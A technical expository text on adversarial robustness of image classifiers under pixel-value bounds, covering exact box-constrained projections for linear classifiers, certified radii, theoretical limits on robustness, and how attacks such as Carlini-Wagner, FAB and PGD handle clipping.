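A short argument shows that the resulting s is optimal. Let s′ be any other choice that stays within the ranges and lowers the margin by at least m. Then

$$\tfrac12\sum_i s_i'^2 \;\ge\; L(s',\lambda) \;\ge\; L(s(\lambda),\lambda) \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_i s_i(\lambda)^2.$$

The first inequality holds because s′ lowers the margin by at least m, so its penalty term is zero or negative. The second holds because s(λ) minimises L. The final equality holds because s(λ) lowers the margin by exactly m, so its penalty term is zero.

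The equation for λ is easy to solve because G never decreases and is a straight line between a few breakpoints. Pixel i reaches its bound at λ = $r_i/a_i$, and it stays there for every larger λ. So the pixels reach their bounds in a fixed order, and there are at most d + 1 sets to consider instead of $2^d$. In the example:

| λ | Pixel that reaches its bound | Total fall in the margin, G(λ) |
|---|---|---|
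| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.067 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.1 |

The required fall of 1.5 lies between 0.93 and 1.85. In that interval, pixels 1 and 2 are at their bounds and pixels 3 and 4 are free, so G(λ) = 0.6 + 5λ. Setting this equal to 1.5 gives λ = 0.18, as before.

Sorting the d breakpoints takes time proportional to d log d. One more pass through the list finds the right interval if the program keeps running totals of the fall in the margin from pixels at their bounds and of the squared weights of the other pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko prove the same O(d log d) running time for l1, l2 and l-infinity. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, d log₂ d is only about 36,000. Croce and Hein note that, except for shallow models, this projection takes much less computation than running the network and computing its gradients.

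The program sorts different quantities for the other two norms. In l-infinity, the unknown is the common step t and the breakpoints are the pixels' ranges, so the program sorts by range. In l1, a pixel jumps from not moving to using its whole range once λ exceeds $1/a_i$, so the program sorts by weight. At λ = 1/2 in the example, pixels 1 and 2 have used their whole ranges, pixel 4 has not moved, and pixel 3 is exactly at the threshold and supplies the rest of the change needed to reach the decision boundary.

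The last line of Hein and Andriushchenko's printed algorithm for the l-infinity method swaps the two signs of the weights, so implementations should follow their lemma instead. In the four-pixel example, that line would brighten pixels 1 and 2 and darken pixels 3 and 4 by 0.3 each, which would raise the margin from 1.5 to 4.5.

### Solving again after clipping

Liu and colleagues reach the same solution without sorting. They start with the unconstrained formula, clip the pixels that go out of range, keep those pixels fixed at their bounds, and solve again for the others. They repeat this until every pixel is in range. In the example, this takes three rounds in each norm:

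| Round | Pixels fixed beforehand | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.15 | 0.274 | 0.375 |
| 2 | pixel 1 | 0.25 | 0.401 | 0.50 |
| 3 | pixels 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.449 | 0.65 |

The method works because fixing a pixel at its bound leaves more of the margin for the other pixels to remove. Those pixels must then change more in the next round, so a fixed pixel never has to be released. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the loop usually ended within five rounds.

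Stopping early is safe for a certificate, because a certified radius is valid as long as it does not exceed the true minimum. Each round solves a problem in which some pixels are still free to leave the box, so its answer cannot be larger than that minimum, as the table shows. The paper calls the value after an early stop an upper bound on the minimum, but this appears to be a slip.

An alternative to this is to clip after every step and reapply the unconstrained formula to all the pixels, including those already at their bounds. For a linear classifier in l-infinity or l2, this procedure also converges to the right answer if an adversarial image exists. Its steps all point in the same direction, so several clipped steps have the same effect as one longer clipped step, which is the form the optimal solution takes. But it can converge slowly. In the l-infinity example, the margin falls from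 1.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.27, and each later step removes only 30% of the remaining margin.

In l1 the same procedure can get stuck immediately. The formula selects pixel 1 because it has the largest weight, clipping cancels the move, and the next step selects pixel 1 again. This could explain the earlier result on VGG-16, where clipping an l1 attack at every iteration did not help. A network's gradient varies between points, but an attack that hasn't moved gets the same gradient again.

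### When no adversarial image exists

Pixels can lower the margin by at most $\sum_i a_i r_i$, the total they achieve when each one uses its whole range. In the example, that is

$$4 \times 0 + 3 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.1.$$

If only the constant in the margin formula changes, from 2.4 to 3.1, the margin at x becomes 2.2. The lowest margin within the pixel bounds is then 0.1, at (0, 0, 1, 1). Because this is positive, every image within the bounds gets the same label, and the box-constrained distance is infinite in every norm. The unconstrained distances are only 0.22 in l-infinity, 0.402 in l2 and 0.55 in l1.

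A program should compare m with this sum before it looks for a solution. The optimality proof of Liu and colleagues assumes that some valid image lies strictly beyond the plane where the scores tie, and here no such image exists. If the linear classifier only approximates a network, a direction to move in may still be useful to an attack. Croce and Hein therefore return the corner of the box closest to the plane, which is (0, 0, 1, 1) in the example.

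### A correct certificate with half the radius

For the original classifier, with a margin of 1.5, a certificate of l-infinity radius 0.15 over all real vectors is correct. It is also the largest possible, because the two scores tie at the vector (−0.15, 0.05, 0.65, 0.65), which lies at exactly that distance. Yet no image at a distance of less than 0.30 changes the label.

The difference matters if a user wants to know whether the label is safe against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. For images it is, but a certificate over all real vectors cannot establish this, because some real vectors within 0.2 do change the label. With the margin of 2.2, the best certificate over all real vectors has a radius of 0.22, although no change that keeps the pixels within their bounds would change the label.

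### From linear classifiers to networks

These formulas are useful for neural networks because attacks and certificates both replace the network with linear functions near an image. They do this differently, and the resulting distances have different meanings.

An attack can treat the gradients of the network's scores at x as constant and solve the resulting linear problem. The solution gives which pixels to change and by how much, but these changes may not change the network's label. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore vary the margin that the linear problem has to remove, using a binary search to find a point on the network's decision boundary. Other attacks recompute the gradients and project again. In either case, the linear distance is only an estimate and may be above or below the true distance.

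To certify a network, Liu and colleagues construct a linear function for each rival class that never exceeds the network's lead over that class anywhere in a chosen norm ball. Wherever all these functions are positive in the ball, the label cannot change. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the ball's radius and the distance to the nearest plane where one of the functions is zero. Measuring that distance within the box of valid pixel values gives a certificate over images.

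The method of Croce and colleagues also uses distances to planes. It works within the region around x where a ReLU network is linear, which is bounded by planes where a ReLU switches on or off. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the method measures the distance from x to 1,024 such planes, as well as to those on which two scores tie. The smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the network's robustness.

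To avoid solving the box-constrained problem for every plane, Croce and colleagues first compute all the unconstrained distances and sort them from smallest to largest. They then solve the box-constrained problems in that order, and stop when the smallest box-constrained distance so far is below the next unconstrained distance. Suppose the unconstrained distances to three planes are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, and the box-constrained distance to the nearest is 0.30. The plane at 0.25 could still be closer than 0.30 inside the box, so the program has to check it. It can skip the plane at 0.40, whose box-constrained distance is at least 0.40. In their experiments, including the pixel bounds raised the lower bounds by 20% on average, which was sometimes enough to prove the exact minimum.

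## How much the pixel bounds matter, by norm and by image

In the four-pixel example, the pixel bounds multiplied the distances by between 1.64 and 2. For other images, this factor depends on two effects. First, a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which matters even for the smallest perturbations. Second, no pixel can move by more than 1, which matters only if the attacker's budget (the largest norm allowed) is big enough that a longer move would otherwise help. Starting at a bound makes the most difference in l-infinity and hardly any in l1, while the limit of 1 matters mainly in l1.

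### Pixels that start at a bound

Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image at a corner of the box, so that every pixel is fully black or fully white. Suppose each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size and whatever the pixel's value. The attacker would then like to push about half of the pixels out of the box, and cannot move them at all. The other half are free to move by up to 1. If the margin is so small that no free pixel runs out of range, the attacker's problem is the unconstrained one with only the free pixels in it:

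$$\frac{\rho_{\text{box}}}{\rho} = \frac{\|w\|_q}{\|w_{\text{free}}\|_q}.$$

For l-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Half of the pixels contribute about half of that sum, so the distance doubles. For l2, the sum of the squared weights halves, so the distance grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41.

In l1, only the largest absolute weight matters. The pixel with that weight has an even chance of being free, in which case the bounds change nothing. If it is blocked, the attacker uses the pixel with the next largest weight, which is usually almost as good. With 784 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the largest free weight is on average only about 6% below the largest overall.

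If only a share $s$ of the pixels is at a bound and the rest can move in either direction, the bounds block a share $s/2$ of all pixels, and the factor for the $\ell_p$ norm is $(1 - s/2)^{-(1 - 1/p)}$.

| Share of pixels at 0 or 1 | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.03 | about 1 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.15 | about 1 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.29 | about 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.41 | about 1 |

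An MNIST digit belongs near the bottom of this table because of its black background. A natural photograph usually belongs near the top, since most of its pixels have intermediate values and only deep shadows and overexposed areas reach a bound.

For a trained classifier, the assumption of random signs is doubtful. It is most plausible at the edges of an MNIST image, where some pixels are black in every training example. The training gradient for a linear classifier's weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is zero for these pixels, and their weights keep whatever random values they started with. (If the training also shrinks all weights over time, these weights approach zero and the pixels stop mattering to either distance.)

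In the middle of the image, training determines the signs. To turn a 3 into an 8, an attacker has to brighten black pixels on the left side of the digit, which keeps them inside the box. The factor is close to 1 if most of the harmful moves are like this, even though nearly every pixel is at a bound, but it can be far above 2 if most of them point out of the box. So the table gives a baseline for MNIST, and finding the factor for a particular digit and classifier requires the exact calculation.

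### No pixel can move by more than 1

For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard budget in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and they use 12 in l1. They conclude that the box matters most in l1 because that budget is so much larger. The raw numbers can be compared here, though such comparisons between norms are often misleading. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one pixel changes that pixel by exactly the budget in all three norms, which is about 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

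If every pixel of an image is mid-grey (0.5), the pixel bounds have no effect on the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 or the l2 ball of radius 0.5, because both lie entirely inside the box. But the l1 ball of radius 12 extends outside the box, and includes a vector with one pixel at 12.5.

Without pixel bounds, a concentrated change is the best l1 attack on a linear function, but an l2 attacker has no use for one. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each by only 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

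The table gives a rough estimate of how much the pixel bounds reduce the drop in the margin that each attacker can cause, as a share of the drop without bounds. The calculation assumes a linear classifier with 3,072 normally distributed weights and an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget.

| Norm | Budget | Pixel values spread uniformly over 0 to 1 | Every pixel at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
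| l-infinity | 8/255 | 1.6% | 50% |
| l2 | 0.5 | under 1% | 29% |
| l1 | 12 | about 20% | about 20% |

In l-infinity with uniform pixel values, only the few pixels within 8/255 of the relevant bound are affected, and they lose half of their move on average. Without pixel bounds, the l1 attacker would put all 12 units on the largest weight, which is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. With them, the attacker has to spread the units over roughly the 25 largest weights, which average about 3.0 standard deviations from zero. If every pixel is at 0 or 1, the attacker needs only 12 pixels that can move in the right direction, but has to skip about as many that can't, so the average weight is the same.

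So Croce and Hein's ordering holds for images with mostly intermediate values, such as the photographs in CIFAR-10. The ordering reverses at a corner of the box, where l-infinity attackers lose the most. The 20% figure also depends on the gradient entries being normally distributed. If a few of a network's gradient entries are much larger than the rest, the l1 attacker loses more.

### How many pixels the best step changes

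Croce and Hein also work out the best l1 step inside the box for a linear function. As in the four-pixel example, the attacker uses up the ranges of the pixels with the largest weights first, but now stops when the budget runs out. (The printed proposition has the order reversed, but the proof sorts the weights correctly.)

The number of pixels changed, k, is therefore the number of ranges that the attacker has to add up to reach the budget ε. If the image is drawn uniformly from the box, the ranges $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. More than m pixels change exactly when the first m ranges fall short of ε, which gives the expected number:

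$$\mathbb{E}[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(R_1 + \dots + R_m \le \varepsilon).$$

For m up to ε the probability is 1, because m ranges can never add up to more than m. That accounts for ⌊ε⌋ + 1 terms, where ⌊ε⌋ is ε rounded down. For m between ε and 2ε the probability is at least 1/2, because the sum is distributed symmetrically around m/2. That adds ⌊2ε⌋ − ⌊ε⌋ terms, provided that ε is at most (d − 1)/2. So

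$$\mathbb{E}[k] \;\ge\; \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon\rfloor + \lfloor 2\varepsilon\rfloor + 2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{\lfloor 3\varepsilon\rfloor + 1}{2}.$$

The paper's proposition gives this bound with +1 in the numerator, but the next sentence has −1. The proof supports +1, so the −1 looks like a mistake. It is harmless, since the smaller lower bound it gives is still true.

For a budget of 12, the bound is 18.5 and the exact expectation is about 24.67. The average range is 0.5, so 12 units take about 24 pixels. The last pixel has, on average, a third of a unit of range left over, which adds another two thirds of a pixel to the expectation.

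Without the box, the best step would change one pixel, whatever the budget. With the box, the number also depends on the image. The best step changes exactly 24 pixels at mid-grey and exactly 12 at a corner of the box. No fixed number suits every image, and the paper's attack, l1-APGD, adjusts the number as it runs.

### Why volume is a poor guide

The fraction of the norm ball's volume that lies outside the pixel box can be a badly misleading measure of how much the bounds matter. A theorem about few-pixel attacks shows that dropping the bounds can have a large effect even when almost none of the volume is outside.

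In the few-pixel threat model, the attacker may change up to t pixels to any values between 0 and 1. The resulting set of images is not convex: the average of two images that differ from x in different pixels may differ from x in as many as 2t. This is awkward for bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs layer by layer and relies on convex sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, identify the smallest convex set that contains all these images, their convex hull. For a greyscale image x, it is

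$$[0,1]^d \;\cap\; \Big\{y : \sum_i u_i(y) \le t\Big\},$$

where $u_i(y)$ is the distance from $x_i$ to $y_i$ as a fraction of the distance from $x_i$ to the bound on that side. Darkening a pixel from 0.8 to 0.6 uses a quarter of the way to black, while brightening it to 0.9 uses half of the way to white. A pixel that starts at a bound can't cross it, because the fraction would be infinite. The set in braces is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and around a mid-grey image it is simply the l1 ball of radius t/2.

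One half of the proof is that the intersection of the box and the polytope contains the hull. This holds because both sets are convex and contain every image with at most t changed pixels.

For the other half, we only need to check the corners of the intersection, since a closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its corners. A corner can't move both ways along any line without leaving the set. If two of its pixels were partway to a bound, one could move slightly further and the other slightly back, or the reverse, so this can't happen. If only one pixel were partway, the fractions would add up to something that isn't a whole number, and so to less than t, which would leave that pixel room to move both ways. So every changed pixel at a corner is at a bound, and there are at most t of them.

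Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also compute that, for d pixels and t = 2, the share of the polytope's volume outside the box is $d/2^d$. This is 37.5% for three pixels and 0.002% for twenty. For any fixed t, the share falls exponentially to zero as the number of pixels grows.

But a linear lower bound gets much looser without the box. A pixel's contribution is the most it can lower a linear score, which is its absolute weight times its available range. The score can fall by the sum of the t largest contributions over the hull, and by t times the largest one over the polytope alone. In the paper's worked example, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and t = 2, the contributions are 11.55, 3 and 1.4. The largest fall is therefore 14.55 over the hull and 23.1 over the polytope, which is more than the 15.95 possible over the whole box with all three pixels free. In the example's tiny network, only the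 bound over the hull is tight enough to prove the property in question.

This happens because the polytope has a long, thin spike for each pixel. At the tip of each spike, that pixel has moved t times its full range. The spikes hold almost no volume, but a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, and the tips are corners.

In experiments on three networks, the researchers let the attacker change up to six pixels within random subsets of up to 200. When the attacker could change more than four pixels, bounds over the plain box proved robustness more often than bounds over the polytope, even though the box is much larger. With twenty pixels and t = 2, its volume is already about two trillion times that of the polytope.

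The same formula applies to the l1 budget on CIFAR-10. Around a mid-grey image, the l1 ball of radius 12 is the polytope with t = 24, and less than one part in $10^{53}$ of its volume lies outside the box. Yet in the rough calculation above, the pixel bounds still reduced the attack's effect by about a fifth.

Volume can also overstate the effect of the pixel bounds. If an image is at a corner of the box, only one part in $2^d$ of a small norm ball around it is inside the box, or about one part in $10^{236}$ for an MNIST-sized image. Yet with random weight signs, the bounds only double the distance to the nearest misclassified input in l-infinity and hardly change it in l1.

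### The grey image

Pixel bounds also limit how robust a classifier can be. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the uniform grey image is within an l-infinity distance of 0.5 of every image in the box.

Two images with different labels cannot both have valid certified radii above 0.5, whatever the network, because both certificates would cover the grey image, which can have only one label. The same holds at exactly 0.5 if the certificates include perturbations of that size. Every image with a radius above 0.5 must therefore have the same label as the grey image. A single image can still have a much larger radius, and if the classifier gives every image the same label, they all do.

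In l2 and l1, the corresponding argument uses the midpoint of two images, which is always a valid image because the box is convex. The smaller of the two certified radii can be at most half the distance between the images. For CIFAR-10, that half-distance is at most 27.7 in l2 and 1,536 in l1, so the limit is too high to matter much at the usual budgets. Even the l-infinity limit of 0.5 is about sixteen times the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

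### Are adversarial examples inevitable in the box?

The grey image limits what two images can have in common. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove a much stronger limit for most images of a class, under assumptions about how the images are distributed. Their theorem requires adversarial examples to be valid images, so it gives an upper bound on the minimal distance both with and without pixel bounds.

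They assume that the images of class c have a probability density on the cube $[0,1]^d$ that never exceeds some number $U_c$. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U_c = 1$, and one spread evenly over half of it has $U_c = 2$. They also assume that the classifier assigns the label c to at most half of the cube, which has to be true of all classes but one. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial image within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

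$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The paper prints 2π in the exponent here, but its own more general inequality gives π.)

The proof starts from the inputs that do not get the label c, which fill at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for how much a set grows when we add all points within a given distance. Here it shows that the points within ε of these inputs fill nearly the whole cube. The remaining points are the safe images, and their volume is at most the fraction in the formula. A class with density at most $U_c$ therefore places probability at most $U_c$ times that fraction on them.

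For a class that fills half of the cube evenly, the formula with ε = 1 gives at least 98.6%. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, even though two random images of CIFAR-10's size are typically about 22.6 apart. This would be a serious problem if real images were spread evenly through the cube.

They are not, and the result is very sensitive to $U_c$. If a class of images with 3,072 pixel values each is spread evenly over a smaller cube, where each pixel uses only half of the range from 0 to 1, then $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$. The guarantee is then vacuous until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

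In l-infinity, the theorem is weak even for spread-out classes. At 8/255 the formula is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose a classifier looks only at whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. If images are spread evenly over the cube, about 94% of them keep their label under any l-infinity perturbation of 8/255, so the weak guarantee is not a failure of the proof.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways their result might be avoided. Images might lie on a low-dimensional surface in the cube, where the density is infinite. They reply that an attacker can first add a little random noise, which gives the surface some volume. A classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube, but then an attacker can push images into that region.

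They also test whether having more pixels makes classifiers easier to fool, by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the l2 perturbation that suffices to fool every possible classifier, just as it doubles the l2 norm of the image. Higher resolution alone therefore doesn't make robust classification harder. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels, even though the two datasets have about the same number of inputs. They attribute this difference at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers $U_c$. Digits may also be harder to perturb because their pixels start at the bounds, but under the random-sign model this can increase the required l2 perturbation by a factor of only about 1.4.

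Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about the distribution by counting all possible images equally. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, their theorems imply that in any class containing at most half of all possible images, fewer than 2.3% of the members are safe against every l2 perturbation of size 3.43. The same limit applies to safety against every change to 85 of the 3,072 pixel values. They also show that the rate at which these bounds grow with image width cannot be improved, because a classifier that compares the total brightness with a threshold comes within a constant factor of them.

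The result is unconditional, but it is about the set of all possible images, almost all of which look like static. A classifier could be fragile on static and still be robust on photographs. As the paper points out, the result also applies to a person who labels images on a screen, so it can't explain why networks are easier to fool than people.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reverse the density assumption in their reply, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. But a robust classifier does exist if each class has its own small region and these regions are far enough apart. In their example on a sphere, one class is so concentrated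 around a point that the corresponding bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous, and a simple linear classifier is robust. Their necessary condition assumes that no allowed perturbation takes an input out of the domain, so it does not account for the effect of pixel bounds.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, resized high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and compared the classes at each size. The region that a class occupies shrank exponentially, relative to the cube, as the resolution rose. In that case $U_c$ grows exponentially, and the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues can become empty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the related theorem for spheres as a warning about geometry rather than a sufficient explanation of practical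 adversarial examples.

Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolutions for several network designs, including some built for robustness. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible. Results on the enlarged MNIST digits suggest that training is at least partly responsible. Ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool on the larger digits, although the theorem shows that the best possible classifier would not. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, the perturbation needed roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit.

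## How attacks search for the nearest valid image

For a linear classifier, sorting the pixels once is enough to find the nearest valid image with another label. An attack on a neural network has to search in many small steps, and any step can push pixels out of range. How the attack brings them back into range affects how close its final image is to the original, and therefore how tight an upper bound it gives on the box-constrained distance.

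### Clipping or changing variables

Carlini and Wagner choose a wrong class and look for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

In their best version, h is the amount by which the chosen class's score falls below the highest other score, or zero if it doesn't. The number c sets how much the label matters relative to the size of δ. A binary search looks for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label, because with a larger c, reaching that label dominates the search and the size of δ has little influence. They wanted to use Adam, a standard optimiser, but it has no built-in way to enforce pixel bounds, so they compared three ways of adding them.

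The simplest way to keep the image valid is to clip every pixel to the allowed range after each step. This can go wrong if the optimiser uses momentum, because each step then depends on a running average of earlier ones. Clipping moves the pixel back into range but leaves that average unchanged. The updates may therefore keep pushing a white pixel out of range for several steps after the gradient has begun to point towards a darker value.

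An attack can also leave the pixels unbounded and clip inside the objective, replacing h(x + δ) with h(clip(x + δ)). This is the unconstrained attack on the clipped classifier g from earlier. If a pixel has risen to 1.3, the network receives 1, as it would at 1.2 or 1.4. The derivative of h(clip(x + δ)) with respect to that pixel is therefore zero, so it doesn't indicate whether a value below 1 would be better.

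The third treatment introduces a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every choice of w gives a valid image, so the optimiser can move w freely. Carlini and Wagner see this as a smoothed form of clipping inside the objective that avoids clipping's flat spots. But the tanh mapping is still nearly flat close to the bounds. A pixel with value z changes with w at a rate of 2z(1 − z), which is 0.5 at mid-grey, about 0.02 at z = 0.01 and zero at black. A fully black pixel corresponds to w = −∞, and Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly in a footnote to avoid a division by zero. Adam partly compensates for the flatness because it enlarges the steps of variables with small gradients.

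They tested the treatments on 1,000 MNIST instances. With the best choice of h, every attack succeeded, and the average l2 distances were as follows:

| Treatment | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change variables with tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

The distances with clipping inside the objective are 12% to 27% larger than the best in each column, so using that attack alone would make the same network look that much more robust. Plain clipping did as well as tanh, so the problem with momentum hardly shows in these averages. Carlini and Wagner still used tanh in their l2 attack.

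### FAB: project inside the box, then move back

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow, because it repeats a long search for many values of c. DeepFool is faster, but it doesn't try to get closer to the original image once the label has changed. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original. Let x be the original image and z the current point, which starts at x. Each iteration has four steps:

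1. **Linearise.** FAB replaces the scores near z with linear functions and selects the nearest plane on which a wrong class ties with the original one.
2. **Project.** It finds the point p on this plane, inside the box, that is nearest to z, and the point q on the plane, inside the box, that is nearest to x. Both come from the exact method for linear classifiers, including the fallback to a corner of the box if the plane misses it.
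3. **Step.** It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly past the plane:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}\big((1-\alpha)\,(z + \eta(p - z)) + \alpha\,(x + \eta(q - x))\big).$$

4. **Move back.** If z_new has a different label, FAB records it if it is the closest so far, and then moves 10% of the way back towards x. The next iteration starts from there.

The overshoot factor η was 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Overshooting helps the attack cross the real boundary, which the plane only approximates. The weight α is the distance from z to p divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from x to q, capped at 0.1 on these datasets. When z is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays near z, where the linear approximation is most reliable.

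After the last iteration, FAB takes the best point it has found and searches the line segment between it and x for a closer one. It does this by treating the scores as linear along the segment and solving for the tie. (The printed formula has the sign of one term reversed, so that it would step away from x.)

FAB always produces a valid image, but it chooses a plane using the unconstrained formula, which ignores the box. It may therefore miss the plane that is nearest inside the box.

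In the four-pixel example, the exact l-infinity distance is 0.30. A single iteration with overshoot η = 1.05 takes the image to (0, 0, 0.815, 0.815), and the search along the segment then gives a distance of about 0.306. This is slightly too large because moving back along the segment also lifts pixel 2 off its bound, while the optimal solution keeps it there.

Croce and Hein compared attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under an attack with a given budget. A stronger attack produces lower robust accuracy. The table gives averages over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, with 100 random restarts for FAB.

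| Norm | DeepFool or SparseFool | Best other attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| l2 | 56.1% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| l1 | 64.5% | 35.8% | 29.5% |

The best attack other than FAB differed by norm. FAB was also faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack, taking 161 seconds with ten restarts for 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 944 seconds. On a subset of ImageNet, the usual fixed-budget attack was slightly stronger than FAB in l-infinity and l2, by 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, but FAB was stronger in l1.

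Croce and Hein's experiments do not show that the exact projection accounts for FAB's large gains over DeepFool, which projects without the box and then clips. They tested the pull towards x, the backward step and the restarts, and found that each helped, but they did not run FAB with DeepFool's projection in place of their own.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, also put the pixel bounds into the linear step. Their attack alternates between moving to the linearised boundary and reducing the distance to x. For the first move, it solves again after clipping, much as Liu and colleagues do for certificates. The paper argues that this makes the search converge faster than clipping the solution afterwards.

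### A perturbation that shrinks after its size was set

Many attacks search for the most harmful image within a fixed budget ε, rather than for the smallest perturbation. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) describes and corrects a different error that clipping causes in these attacks. An attack chooses a direction, scales it to norm ε, adds it to the image and clips the result. If clipping changes any pixel, the remaining perturbation has norm smaller than ε.

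Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5), and an attack moves it in the direction (3, 4) with an l2 budget of 0.5. Scaling the direction to that length gives (0.3, 0.4), and adding it to x gives (1.2, 0.9). Clipping changes this to (1, 0.9), so the actual perturbation is (0.1, 0.4), which has an l2 norm of about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

A researcher who records the intended norm of 0.5 instead of the actual 0.41 makes the model look too robust, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds, an adversarial image exists at 0.41. If it fails, it has only tested a perturbation of 0.41 and has not used the rest of the budget.

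Making the scale larger restores some of the lost norm but also causes more clipping. Earlier code dealt with this by binary search. Rauber and Bethge instead solve for the scale directly. If $r_i$ is the pixel's available range in the chosen direction, the scale η has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \min\big(|\delta_i|^p\,\eta^p,\; r_i^p\big) = \varepsilon^p.$$

The left side is linear in $\eta^p$ between breakpoints, which occur where a pixel reaches its bound. The program can therefore find η by sorting the breakpoints, as in the exact l2 method for linear classifiers. In the example, the first pixel contributes 0.1² and the second 16η², so 0.01 + 16η² = 0.25 and η is about 0.122. The image becomes (1, 0.99), at a distance of exactly 0.5. There is no solution if the norm is below ε even with every pixel pushed to its bound.

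The method corrects the length of a perturbation but doesn't check whether its direction was the best one. For a linear classifier, rescaling the gradient this way gives the best perturbation in l2, because it produces the same proportional moves, cut off at the bounds, as the exact method, but it generally doesn't in l1. Rauber and Bethge report no experiments, so the size of the effect on measured robustness remains open.

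### Why the order of two projections matters in l1

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the allowed set by moving it to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. For images, the allowed set is the part of the norm ball inside the box. Carlini and Wagner use the name "projected gradient descent" for clipping to the box alone.

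In l-infinity, the exact projection is easy to compute by clipping each pixel to the range from the larger of 0 and $x_i - \varepsilon$ to the smaller of 1 and $x_i + \varepsilon$. The exact projection is harder to compute in l1. Two earlier attacks approximated it by projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping. They were SLIDE, introduced by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in 2019, and an attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter from 2020.

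To see the difference, take x = (0.9, 0.5) again, with an l1 budget of 0.4. Suppose the gradient step brightens both pixels by 0.4, to (1.3, 0.9).

- **Ball, then box.** The total change is 0.8, twice the budget. Projecting onto the l1 ball reduces both changes by 0.2 and gives (1.1, 0.7). Clipping then gives (1, 0.7), at an l1 distance of 0.3 from x.
- **Ball and box together.** The first pixel can use only 0.1 of the budget, which leaves 0.3 for the second. The nearest allowed point to (1.3, 0.9) is (1, 0.8), at an l1 distance of 0.4.

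The shortcut wastes a quarter of the budget on the part of the change to pixel 1 that clipping then removes. If the margin is 0.38 and falls by the total increase in brightness, only the exact projection changes the label at once.

Repeating the same gradient step with the shortcut helps, but slowly. The distances are 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, so the label changes only at the fourth step. Each step uses half of the remaining budget because one of the two pixels is at its bound. If nine of every ten pixels the attack pushes were at their bounds, each step would use only a tenth of the remaining budget.

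Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem either. Clipping first gives (1, 0.9), and projecting that onto the l1 ball gives (0.95, 0.85). This point uses the whole budget, but it is further from (1.3, 0.9) than (1, 0.8) is.

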